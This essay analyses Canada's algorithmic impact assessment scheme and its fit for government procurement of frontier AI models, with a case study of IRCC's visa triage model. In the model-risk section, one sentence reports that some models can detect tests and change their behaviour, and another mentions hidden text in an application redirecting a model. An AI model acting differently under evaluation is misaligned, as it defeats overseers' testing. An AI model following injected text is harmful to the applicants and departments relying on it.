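# Whether public-sector algorithmic impact assessments could govern government purchases of frontier AI models

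## The question, and what governments buy when they buy a frontier model

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of how an automated system could affect people, which officials complete before they use the system. Canada has the best documented scheme. Its Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive) in force since 2019. The Directive requires most federal departments to complete an AIA for systems that make or support official decisions, if they developed, bought or significantly changed those systems after 1 April 2020. Rules like these developed around tools with one purpose, such as software that sorts visa applications. Governments now also buy general-purpose AI models, and the same model can tidy one employee's email and summarise a benefits claim for another.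 Whether existing assessments can govern such purchases depends partly on what an assessment is and partly on what a government gets when it buys a model.

### What an impact assessment is

Algorithmic impact assessments grew out of impact assessments in environmental, human rights and privacy policy. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) calls the method promising because it both describes a system's harms and provides a way to identify who must remedy them. The report also warns against reducing the process to self-assessment and narrow technical measures.

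In Canada, the assessment is an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, and their score places the project at one of four impact levels. That level determines the requirements the project must meet. The questions cover the decision, the people subject to it, the data, the algorithm, how long the effects last, and whether they can be reversed. Departments then publish the result.

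A privacy impact assessment is narrower and covers what a system does with personal information. Canadian officials record in the AIA whether they have completed one, so it counts as one safeguard among many. A system can handle every record lawfully and still lead officers to refuse people they should not.

A technical evaluation measures how a model behaves on chosen tests. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), for example, compares more than 30 language models in Dutch on quality, bias and efficiency, in an overview that non-experts in government can read. This comparison helps a ministry choose between models, but it doesn't measure what happens to a claimant when the chosen model gets a summary wrong. That depends on who reads the summary and whether the claimant can appeal.

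An audit usually happens after launch and is done by outsiders. *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes risk assessments, done before deployment by the people who create or commission a system, from audits, done afterwards by researchers, journalists or regulators. The report was published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, with the charity DataKind UK. One of its examples of an audit is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three commercial facial recognition services and found that the services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A follow-up study repeated the test a year later, after all three companies had released new versions, and found that error rates for that group had fallen by between 17.7% and 30.4%. Some writers now also call an outside inspection before launch an audit.

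### Models, systems and the frontier

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make something people can use. The difference matters here because impact assessments examine systems, while much of what is new about these purchases is in the model.

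A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many systems. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), adds that this holds however the supplier puts the model on the market. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable available at a given time, so an unchanged model can leave the frontier when better ones appear. EU law uses a fixed threshold for a related idea. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations).

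Frontier models also have the shortest track records, so a department that wants the newest model has to assess it with the least evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment with nominees from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which abilities grow quickly but evidence about risks comes slowly.

### Five forms of purchase

*Foundation models in the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) lists four routes by which models reach government. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options by how much control the government keeps. Someone filling in an assessment would do well to distinguish five forms of purchase, because the department knows and controls different things in each.

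Staff licences for an assistant are the simplest purchase. The department pays for a chat service such as ChatGPT, and each employee decides what to use it for. The supplier knows how it trained the model and decides which version staff get. The department knows what the supplier publishes, typically in a system card (a report on a model's tests, abilities and known faults). It may know less than it thinks about how its own staff use AI. One local government leader told the Ada Lovelace Institute about finding out at a staff away day that many colleagues were already using ChatGPT, inside and outside work.

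With hosted access, the department's developers send text to a model on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers and build the replies into their own tool. Lu and colleagues describe this as the fastest route, with almost no hardware to buy. However, data leaves the government's network, and the department relies on the supplier for security and availability. A dedicated copy of the model, which can cost more when use is light, may keep the data inside an approved cloud and stop the version from changing unexpectedly. Either way, the department knows the instructions it wrote, the records it attached and the tests it ran, but not the inner workings of the model, which remain with the supplier. SkillsFuture Singapore, a state training agency, uses a purchased model to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter while keeping the case data in a private database.

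A model can also arrive as a feature of software the government already uses. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes one case in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The agency that runs much of federal purchasing bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a customer-service chatbot with it, which the seller had offered although the agency had not listed one as a requirement. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), report that US states also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts that now include it. Knowledge is most scattered in these cases, because the developer understands the model, the software company knows how its product uses the model, and the department may not realise there is a model to assess.

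A finished system built on a model most resembles the tools governments wrote their rules for, because it has a name and a task. The seller controls the design and may train the model further on government data, but a seller that did not develop the model depends on the developer much as the department does. How much the department can find out depends on the contract. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, told GAO that, to meet deadlines, they had used an existing contract for a hazard-planning tool and then could not require the seller to test it after the award. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that tailored packaging can make a product look purpose-built while the general-purpose model inside keeps all its dispositions.

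Finally, a government can run a model on its own computers. It can license a commercial model or use an open-weight one, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone may download. The government then controls the version and the data, and can shut the model down. It can also test an open-weight model as it likes without asking the developer. It still doesn't learn how the model was made. Lu and colleagues note that most "open-source" models come with their weights but without full details of the training process or data.

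Access is of limited use without staff who have the expertise to use it. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review described a shortage of experts such as data scientists and software engineers, and a team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write good criteria for choosing between bidders. GAO picked its 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common these problems are. Most of the contracts it examined bought services rather than products, so the supplier keeps running the system after the department has assessed it, and may change it.

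### The argument in six premises

Suppose a department wants its AIA to govern a purchase, in the sense that the assessment settles whether to buy, on what terms and for which uses. Six things must then be true:

1. The use falls within the rules.
2. Officials can assign an impact level that tracks the risk.
3. Qualified people can review the system.
4. The department can audit it.
5. The assessment stays valid as the model changes.
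6. The result can alter or stop the purchase.

The premises must all hold, however strong any one of them is. For example, an excellent review of a system does not help if the contract already commits the department to three years of payments.

None of the six premises can be taken for granted. Canada's rules cover administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and a staff licence may involve no such decisions until an employee opens a client's file. On the second premise, the Government of Canada tells officials to pick the lowest-scoring answer to any question they can't answer, so knowing less about a model can lower its risk score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that peer review applies from impact level II upward. Peer review needs reviewers who can see enough of the system to judge it.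 Audit and reassessment need the supplier's cooperation in nearly every form of purchase. On the sixth premise, Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and these project dates may not match the contract's schedule.

Which premise is weakest depends on how the government buys the model. A model on government computers nearly satisfies the fifth premise by itself, since it stays the same until the department changes it. For staff licences, the first premise is the hardest to satisfy. For features inside existing software, it is the sixth, because there may be no separate purchase to stop.

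### Does the risk lie in the use or in the model?

On one view, harm arises from how a model is used, so it is enough to assess uses. Canada's rules take this approach. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer but not one that directs a client to government websites, though the same model could run both. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI readiness in the public sector*, a guide for public buyers, likewise advises assessing risks and impacts for specific use cases. This is sensible because a wrong answer does little harm in a brainstorming session and a great deal in an asylum file, and the department is better placed than the supplier to know how it will use the model. Safeguards for individuals, such as written reasons or a right of appeal, are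 also attached to the use, and they can help whatever went wrong inside the model.

The opposing view is that some risks belong to the model, and that someone must judge them before anyone buys it. Relins and Birks, who write about policing, compare general-purpose models with narrow tools. To make a program that predicts reoffending, engineers must define the task, label past cases with the right answer and measure errors, and they can then compare error rates between ethnic groups. Building the tool therefore generates much of the evidence about its safety. A general-purpose model comes with no such evidence for the task at hand, because a new application requires only a prompt, and open-ended text often has no agreed right answer to score against. Even when it does, the score can be misleading. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 test by Rein in which AI-written code passed automatic checks but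 was frequently still unfit for use. They take the model as their unit of analysis because traits such as learned bias carry over into every system that uses it. They want a pause on operational use in policing until adequate evidence exists, and an independent national safety infrastructure to produce that evidence.

In Canada, the advocacy group AIGS Canada has made a similar case to the Treasury Board. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws comparisons with nuclear power and aviation and calls for mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. This position is somewhat stronger when many offices use the same model. If fifty do, a fault that looks minor in each office's assessment may be serious across all of them, and no single assessment would show the combined effect.

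But judging the model first also has a problem. Relins and Birks hold that behaviour harmless in one deployment may do harm in another. If so, no test of the model alone can clear it for every use. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to a press release published by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A test before purchase can still reveal reasons to reject a model, but passing it is weaker grounds for approval.

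So the dispute is largely about which faults a department can notice and contain itself. An officer who checks a summary against the file can catch an invented fact, but will probably miss a slight, consistent slant across thousands of summaries, or a security weakness that lets hidden text in an applicant's letter redirect the model.

### The middle view

The Ada Lovelace Institute took a position between these two in its 2023 review of foundation models, its term for general-purpose models. The review drew on published literature, expert roundtables and a legal survey, which found that no UK statute on public-sector decision-making explicitly mentioned such models. Officials at the roundtables regarded data protection and equality impact assessments as crucial baseline tools because risk depended so heavily on context. Using a model to draft emails to colleagues, for example, carries different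 risks from using it to draft emails to patients. The institute agreed that assessments were a baseline, but thought they might need strengthening. It also judged that suppliers were best placed to deal with many of the models' faults, during training.

The institute mainly proposed requiring independent audits before deployment, following a three-layer plan from researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Auditors would examine the supplier's management, then the model's abilities and limits, then each application. Limited pilots could be exempt. The institute conceded to critics that tests of a quality such as truthfulness may fail to measure it, and that there were no accepted standards for auditing these models. Some questions are also political. An audit might show that a new fraud detector flags fewer innocent people but a different mix of them,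 and somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

The review was early and had little evidence about practice. Its participants knew of demonstrations and prototypes, but no live system with many users. By August 2025, according to GAO, the US government had announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for use across all its agencies.

Later versions of the middle view focus on the purchase itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 laws, policies and pieces of guidance and found that English local authorities had no clear account of how to buy AI in the public interest. It proposed piloting an AIA standard for procurement. Kim and Kesari propose that US states sort purchases by risk and require sellers to provide a fact sheet to win or renew a contract. Their analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah helps explain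 why, since 5.3% of the provisions addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. A fact sheet would give the department information for its assessment, but the seller writes it, and a seller that built its product on another company's frontier model may know little more about that model than the department does.

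## How Canada's assessment turns answers into an impact level and duties

A Canadian department fills in its own assessment, though it may need the seller's help with some answers. Officials add up points from the answers to get an impact level, which determines who has to approve the system and whether software may refuse someone's application without an official taking part. A small difference in the total can therefore have large effects.

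### The order of steps

The Government of Canada tells officials to consult their department's lawyers at the concept stage, before they develop or buy a system. Among other things, the lawyers should consider whether a supplier's trade secrets would limit the department's ability to test what it buys. Officials then complete the first AIA, preferably as a team that includes people who know the service, the data and the technology. The results page gives the reasons for the system's impact level.

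Before launch, the department completes a second AIA to confirm that its answers describe the system it built, and publishes it in English and French on the government's Open Government Portal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that many questions change tense between the two stages. During design, officials answer whether they will have a documented process for testing data for bias, and before launch they answer whether they do have one. A design-stage score therefore includes credit for promises. If a department signs a contract based on that score and does not keep some of the promises, it may find just before launch that its system belongs at a higher impact level, with duties the contract does not allow for.

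After launch, the department reviews the AIA on a schedule it chooses. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or are rated Level III or IV. The department should also update the AIA when the system's function or the extent of its use changes. Putting the required safeguards in place doesn't lower a system's level, because only a new AIA can change it.

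### The questions and their points

The 65 risk questions fall into six areas, and the points from all six add up to the raw impact score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, risk of fraud, need for new legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed and configured it, a fallback without automation |
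| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrecy, difficulty of explaining results, learning during use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The field, such as social benefits, immigration or policing |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Full or partial automation, and how severe, lasting and reversible the effects are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, who collected the training data |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

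Questions about impact and data account for 107 of the 169 points (63%), while questions about the system and algorithm account for 32 (19%). A project that received the maximum score on every system and algorithm question, and no points elsewhere, would still be at Level I. Some of the data questions do concern the model, such as the one about who collected its training data, but overall the weighting implies that risk lies mainly in how a system is used.

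Much of the impact score depends on officials' judgment. They rate the decision's possible effects on rights, on equality and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment, each on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and write a justification. Two careful teams could rate the same benefits tool differently. Published results can still show the points beside the answers, so readers can see where a score came from. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show them for a machine-learning project meant to reduce the work of recalculating employment insurance claims.

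The questions about the algorithm show that the drafters mainly had classification software in mind. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 wording, officials mark a model as either "discriminative" or "generative", and the examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, both old statistical methods for sorting cases into classes. A model that writes text also counts as generative, but an official relying only on those examples might not realise it. The list of system capabilities includes "content generation", but its description is mostly about sorting, personalising and serving content.

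The other 41 questions produce the mitigation score, which has a maximum of 75. Four of them, worth up to 10 points, are about consultation, including whether the department talked to the people the system will affect most. The remaining 37 are worth up to 65 points and cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Officials report, for example, whether the audit trail identifies the version of the system behind each decision, whether staff log when they override it, and whether people can challenge the outcome. They also report whether information stays in a closed system with no connection to the internet or any other system. A department with hosted access to a model would presumably have to answer no.

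### From points to a level

*R* is the raw impact score and *M* is the mitigation score. The threshold for credit is 80% of the maximum mitigation score, which is 60 points.

- If *M* is below 60, the final score is *R*.
- If *M* is 60 or more, the final score is 0.85 × *R*.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I covers 0 to 25%, Level II 26 to 50%, Level III 51 to 75% and Level IV 76 to 100%.

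Suppose a department wants software that reads applications for a housing benefit and approves or refuses them. The department's answers produce a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169, so the project is at Level III. The department also has 62 mitigation points, two more than it needs for a 15% reduction. This lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the project to Level II.

Under the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this drop from Level III to Level II allows the software to decide alone. At Level III, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. The deputy head, who is the department's most senior official, must also approve the system before it operates. At Level II, the department doesn't need that approval, staff don't have to complete training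 courses, and the department doesn't have to publish documentation about the system alongside its public notice. Both levels require peer review by at least one expert and an explanation for any applicant who is refused.

With 59 mitigation points, the same project would have stayed at Level III. A department gets the full credit at 60 points and none below that, so once it reaches 60 it has no scoring reason to add another safeguard. It can earn the points from any mix of safeguards. The 65 points for data quality, fairness and privacy are enough on their own, so a department can qualify without consulting anyone. In the housing example, points for privacy measures and version logs could help the department remove the official from the final decision, although neither safeguard would catch a misread letter from a landlord.

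The Directive already requires many of the safeguards. Whatever the impact level, departments must test for bias, document the system's decisions and tell people how to challenge them, and the mitigation questions cover all of these. A department can therefore earn part of its discount by complying with the rules.

There is still a reasonable case for the discount. It encourages project teams to plan audit trails and bias tests during design, when they are cheapest to add. Its effect is also limited, because it lowers the level only for projects not far above a boundary, with raw scores of roughly 44 to 49, 86 to 99 or 128 to 149. Above about 149, a project stays at Level IV regardless of its safeguards. A fairer design might give credit gradually, or only for safeguards that address the risks behind the raw score, but it would be harder to calculate and explain.

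### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level, including legal advice, checks on data quality, monitoring of results and information about recourse. Others increase with the level. The table gives the main ones as they stood in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's April 2023 text. The last column gives the changes proposed in the Secretariat's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, so the draft may not match the wording now in force.

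| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Change proposed in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, with published findings | As Level II | At least two experts, with published findings | Reviewers also examine the AIA; an article in a peer-reviewed journal no longer suffices |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III | Notice at Level I too; at Levels III and IV it directs people to the published explanation |
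| Explanation | Published general explanation of common results | Explanation to the person with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II | Explanation to the person covers the main factors and how officers used the output |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | As Level I | A human makes the final decision, with set points for intervention | As Level III | At Levels I and II, humans help check quality and can override decisions; at III and IV they also review outputs |
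| Training | None | Documentation on design and function | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Role-based training at every level, recurring and more technical at III and IV |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board | The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approves at Levels I and II |

From Level II upward, departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a project affects different groups of people. Under the 2024 draft, the analysis should cover the likely effects of the system, its data and the final decision, and identify where data is missing.

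The draft would have changed Level I most, by requiring notice, training and approval, none of which the 2023 text requires at that level. At every level, it would also have added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use them to correct the system. This duty would be useful for a purchased model whose faults appear only in daily work, provided that staff notice them.

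At least some of the proposals seem to have survived. In its instructions for the current questionnaire, the Government of Canada refers to a duty, new in the draft, to approve the AIA as well as review and update it. It also cites two reporting provisions where the 2023 text had one. But the provisions it cites on gender-based analysis and legal advice come later than they did in the draft, so the Secretariat evidently added or split some clauses after the consultation.

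The approval row is the least certain. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, written by a company that helps departments with these assessments, says deputy ministers must authorise both Level II and Level III systems. This matches neither the 2023 text nor the draft. The company may have made a mistake, or the rule may have changed late, in which case the housing project would still need the deputy minister's approval after its discount. The rule on human decisions seems more certain. The 2023 text and the draft both require a human to make the final decision from Level III upward, and Button also says direct human intervention is mandatory only from that level.

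### How the scheme changed

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* contains an early version of the questionnaire, with about 57 questions, which officials designed while the Directive was still a proposal. Departments had a year to comply once the Directive took effect.

The text published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) was narrower than later versions. It covered services to people outside government and excluded national security systems. Departments had to update an AIA when a system's functionality or scope changed, but they did not have to review it on a schedule. A department could therefore leave the assessment alone if its software stayed the same, even if the population it served changed.

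A third review led to broader amendments on 25 April 2023. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had listed the timing of AIA publication among the scheme's challenges. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), departments now had to publish the AIA and the peer review findings, in full or in summary, before launching a system. The amendments also extended the rules to internal services such as hiring and security screening, and strengthened the requirements on bias testing, data governance and explanation. The AIA gained questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. New systems had until October 2023 to comply, and existing ones until April 2024.

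The same amendments lengthened the interval between reviews to two years, but let the government's Chief Information Officer ask for one sooner. A frontier model bought just after one review may well no longer be at the frontier by the next.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat collected comments for the fourth review from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025, according to its *Consultations on the 4th Review* (2024). The Secretariat's *An AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* (2025) reports that the review was complete and that the updates came out in June 2025. Existing systems then had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to both Button and *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American risk framework to Canadian rules. The scheme is still in use, and the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026), updated in October 2026, lists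 AIAs and peer reviews among the government's current resources.

The questionnaire now has 106 questions. An earlier version described by the Government of Canada had 85, of which 51 covered risk and 34 covered mitigation. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found that the Secretariat had also revised the scoring method since 2019, and that the team in charge called the AIA a work in progress. Comparisons over time are therefore unreliable, since a Level II from 2020 and one from 2026 come from different questions and possibly different weights. Even two assessments from late 2025 may have used different versions, because the previous one remained available until the end of that year.

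### Oversight and sanctions

The Office of the Chief Information Officer, part of the Secretariat, maintains the questionnaire, helps officials interpret the questions and guides them through publication. It also oversees compliance, so it supervises the same departments it advises. The Government of Canada tells departments to have supporting documents ready in case someone requests them, but its instructions include no routine check of the score.

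In the 2023 text, a system needs approval from outside the department only at Level IV, where the Treasury Board must agree. At lower levels, the department that wants the system also scores it and approves its operation. Peer reviewers provide another opinion, and under the 2024 draft they would examine the AIA as well as the system. This would help when a department scores a project at Level III that belongs at Level IV. But if a department wrongly scores a project at Level I, no peer reviewer examines it, even though an understated score reduces scrutiny the most at that level.

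The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* includes proposals for signed compliance reports, more monitoring and an annual public summary. Under the accompanying draft, the senior official responsible for a programme would approve a summary of how the system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Chief Information Officer would monitor how departments apply the rules and recommend improvements. The Secretariat would know which systems were coming, and a named official would have to vouch for each one, but the Secretariat would not gain a veto.

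The penalties for breaking the rules are open-ended. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text allows any measure that the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how federal bodies manage public money. It refers officials to a separate compliance framework, which outlines consequences for institutions and individuals. It sets no fixed fine and doesn't provide for automatic shutdown of a system that lacks an AIA. Someone at the centre of government has to decide to act on a breach, and may be reluctant if the system is reducing a backlog that ministers want cleared.

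The Directive's legal force is also open to question. In *Directive*, a legal analysis that uses the Canadian rules as its example, Mabkhout argues that directives guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. The Treasury Board can still discipline a department that ignores them. People outside the government have less recourse. The 2023 text requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, but it contains no procedure for challenging the impact level that allowed software to make it.

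That leaves publication as the main check available to outsiders. Journalists, researchers and lawyers can read the answers and dispute them. But the department only has to publish the answers before launch, and by then it may already have signed the contract and paid for much of the work.

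## The record with visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began sorting visitor visa applications with a statistical model in April 2018 but did not publish an AIA for the system until January 2022. The case is unusually well documented, with a peer review, records that lawyers obtained, court rulings on a related tool and an academic study of applicants' online discussions. The model is also about as easy to assess as officials could hope for, because IRCC built it in-house, for one task, from its own past decisions. Any difficulty with this AIA is likely to be worse for a model that a department buys.

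### How the system sorts applications

Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, interviewed immigration officials about why IRCC started with visitor visas. (Of the 198 people Nalbandian approached on LinkedIn, 89% declined.) Many applications were routine, a refusal usually mattered less than in permanent residence cases, application numbers were rising, and the online forms provided plenty of structured data. China and India together accounted for a third of applications in 2012 and just over half in 2018. IRCC started with online applications from China in April 2018 and added India in August.

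Officers must decide whether each applicant is eligible, which means meeting the requirements of the visa programme, and admissible, which covers matters such as security, crime and health. The model deals only with eligibility.

Every file first goes through rules that officers wrote. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on records released under Canada's access to information law, the Beijing visa office used statistics and past cases to write the rules for China. These rules pick out files that need an officer from the start, such as those involving a criminal record or a child who is travelling alone and needs a consent letter.

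The remaining files go through a decision tree, a model that sorts each file by a series of either-or tests about the applicant until the file reaches an endpoint. To build it, software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that were reliably associated with approval or refusal in past cases. Only one path leads to each endpoint, so anyone who can see the tree can trace why a file reached its endpoint.

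The tree sorts files into three tiers. The system approves eligibility in Tier 1 without an officer's review, while officers decide eligibility in Tier 2 (medium complexity) and Tier 3 (high complexity). An officer then checks every applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision, and only an officer can refuse. *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC* (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019) reports that in the China pilot, the officers' rules removed 38% of online applications, and the model put 40% in Tier 1, 11% in Tier 2 and 12% in Tier 3 (figures are rounded).

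IRCC usually describes the tiers by complexity, but the decision tree was trained on past approvals and refusals, so a "complex" file is partly one that resembles files officers have refused. Laferrière and McPherson, presenting for the department, also used "low risk" and "high risk".

In January 2022, IRCC updated the China and India models and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. Every visitor visa application from overseas now goes through one of the three.

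### Speed, errors and refusals

The best documented benefit is speed. Laferrière and McPherson reported that processing time for a Tier 1 file in the China pilot fell from 6 minutes 48 seconds to 52 seconds, a drop of 87%. IRCC (2022) used the same percentage when it announced the system's extension to all countries, by which time the system had helped to sort more than a million applications. The pilot figure covers only the easiest 40% of one country's files. Averaged over everyone who applied online from China, the reduction is about 2 minutes 20 seconds per application, assuming the other files took as long as before. Processing time is also a poor guide to how long people wait, since a file can spend months in a queue for a review that takes minutes.

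IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for members of parliament, puts the department's spending on advanced analytics at about $15 million over five years. That figure covers all its analytics work, so it can't be compared directly with the time saved on visas.

To check for errors, IRCC gives 10% of each day's Tier 1 files to officers who don't know that the model has approved them. Nalbandian reports that the officers and the model agreed 99% of the time from launch to February 2020. This check is good at catching approvals of applicants an officer would have found ineligible. It can't catch routine applicants whom the model sends to Tier 3, because the sample comes only from Tier 1. And since the model learned from officers' decisions, any prejudice it picked up from them would count as agreement.

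Testing whether triage changed who gets refused would require comparing refusal rates for similar applicants of each nationality before and after 2018. Meurrens Law published approval rates by tier for the period to January 2020, but these can't settle the question because IRCC built the tree to separate likely approvals from the rest. Meurrens Law lists several worries about IRCC's tools, including higher refusal rates and systemic racism, but says they are difficult to confirm because the department has not been open about results. In December 2025, the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA, 2025) wrote to IRCC about arbitrary visitor visa refusals and administrative errors. The letter is evidence of problems in the visa process, but not that the model causes them.

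### What officials wrote in the AIA

Nalbandian explains that the Directive was at first only a best-practice guide for the system, because the system predated April 2020. IRCC had completed a privacy impact assessment for the China pilot (*Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*). The AIA appeared on the Open Government Portal on 21 January 2022, three days before IRCC announced that the system would cover all overseas applications. Officials had scored the system at Level II, which IRCC calls "moderate".

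Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) analysed the document in *Is This Not Enough?* and found that officials had rated the tool's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that it only sorts files and approves some of them.

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a similar tool, which handles work permits inside Canada, shows the same reasoning. Officials answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points. They rated the decision's effects on rights, equality, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point each. They justified these ratings by saying that the tool can't refuse anyone. But the question is about the effects of the decision rather than the software, and a work permit plainly affects someone's economic interests. The tool was rated Level II, with a raw score of 52.

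The officials' reading has some merit, because software that can only approve applications, with a person making every refusal, seems much less dangerous than the decision it contributes to. But sorting has effects of its own. It determines who gets a quick answer and who waits for an officer, and it may influence that officer. According to Das and colleagues, officials stated in the visa AIA that officers would receive no information about the system's analysis. Yet Nalbandian reports that officers have instructions not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 cases unless new information comes up. An officer handling such a file therefore knows that the model approved it, and an officer who has to decide eligibility can guess that it probably didn't, though the daily blind checks make that guess less certain. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

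Readers cannot check much of what the visa AIA reports. Officials reported bias testing, audit trails and logs of overrides, but Das and colleagues found that many of the supporting documents were not public. Officials also gave little detail about which characteristics the model uses or how it defines complexity, partly because only nine of the form's 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. In the work permit AIA, officials answered "no" when asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", and scored no points. Elsewhere on the same form, they wrote that the rules might have to stay hidden from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system. That concern is legitimate, because applicants could tailor their applications to published rules, but outsiders would be no more able to examine hidden rules than a trade secret.

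### The National Research Council's review

Before the launch in 2018, IRCC asked the National Research Council, the government's research agency, to assess its method. The reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", as Das and colleagues quote them, and praised the decision tree for its transparency. They also thought the documentation and choice of software kept the risk of irreproducible results low.

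Much of the review was technical. Relatively few past decisions were refusals, so a model could look accurate while approving nearly everybody. The reviewers described how the developers trained on only some of the approvals so that refusals counted for more. They endorsed retraining the models every three months and recommended that IRCC monitor the settings it used. Three years later, Nalbandian could not establish how often the department retrained the models.

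The reviewers also recommended trying more complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks. IRCC declined because such models would be harder to explain. Someone who worked on the project told Nalbandian that the complex models hadn't performed much better. Rejecting them was probably the most important design choice in the case. Machine learning specialists may naturally look for better predictions, but a department that has to defend its decisions in court has reason to accept slightly worse predictions that it can explain.

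IRCC published the review alongside the AIA. Nalbandian objects that this amounted to the government assessing itself, although the Directive accepts reviewers from government institutions. A bigger problem is that the review predates the Directive and doesn't cover everything in it, as IRCC acknowledges on the page that introduces the documents, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022). The reviewers, working in 2018, also couldn't have examined the model for the rest of the world, which IRCC introduced in January 2022. They sought mainly to assess how the developers built the earlier model and wrote little about how officers behave once it has sorted their work.

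### What applicants wrote on Reddit

To compare the official account with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues coded the AIA and the peer review using a framework that divides public-sector algorithms into bureaucratic process, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. In September 2025 they also collected about 3,200 posts, the oldest from June 2021, from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by theme into 42 clusters, and the researchers closely read the three that dealt specifically with visitor visas, which contained about 5% of the posts.

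"Is this not enough?" identifies three gaps, one of them in knowledge. The peer reviewers could follow the model's logic, but applicants had to compare bank balances and property deeds to work out what officers wanted. One poster described a friend who had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and was still refused for insufficient funds. The poster then asked the question that became the paper's title.

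The researchers also found that officials had not substantially addressed nationality in the AIA. The official documents present the system as a uniform procedure, but applicants wondered whether their passport or an existing American visa would change how IRCC handled their applications.

The last gap is that officials treated the effects of a refusal as reversible, because people can apply again, without accounting for time. One poster, pregnant and due in November, wanted her parents there to help. IRCC had already refused them once, and she was afraid that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Reapplying the following year would have been too late for the birth.

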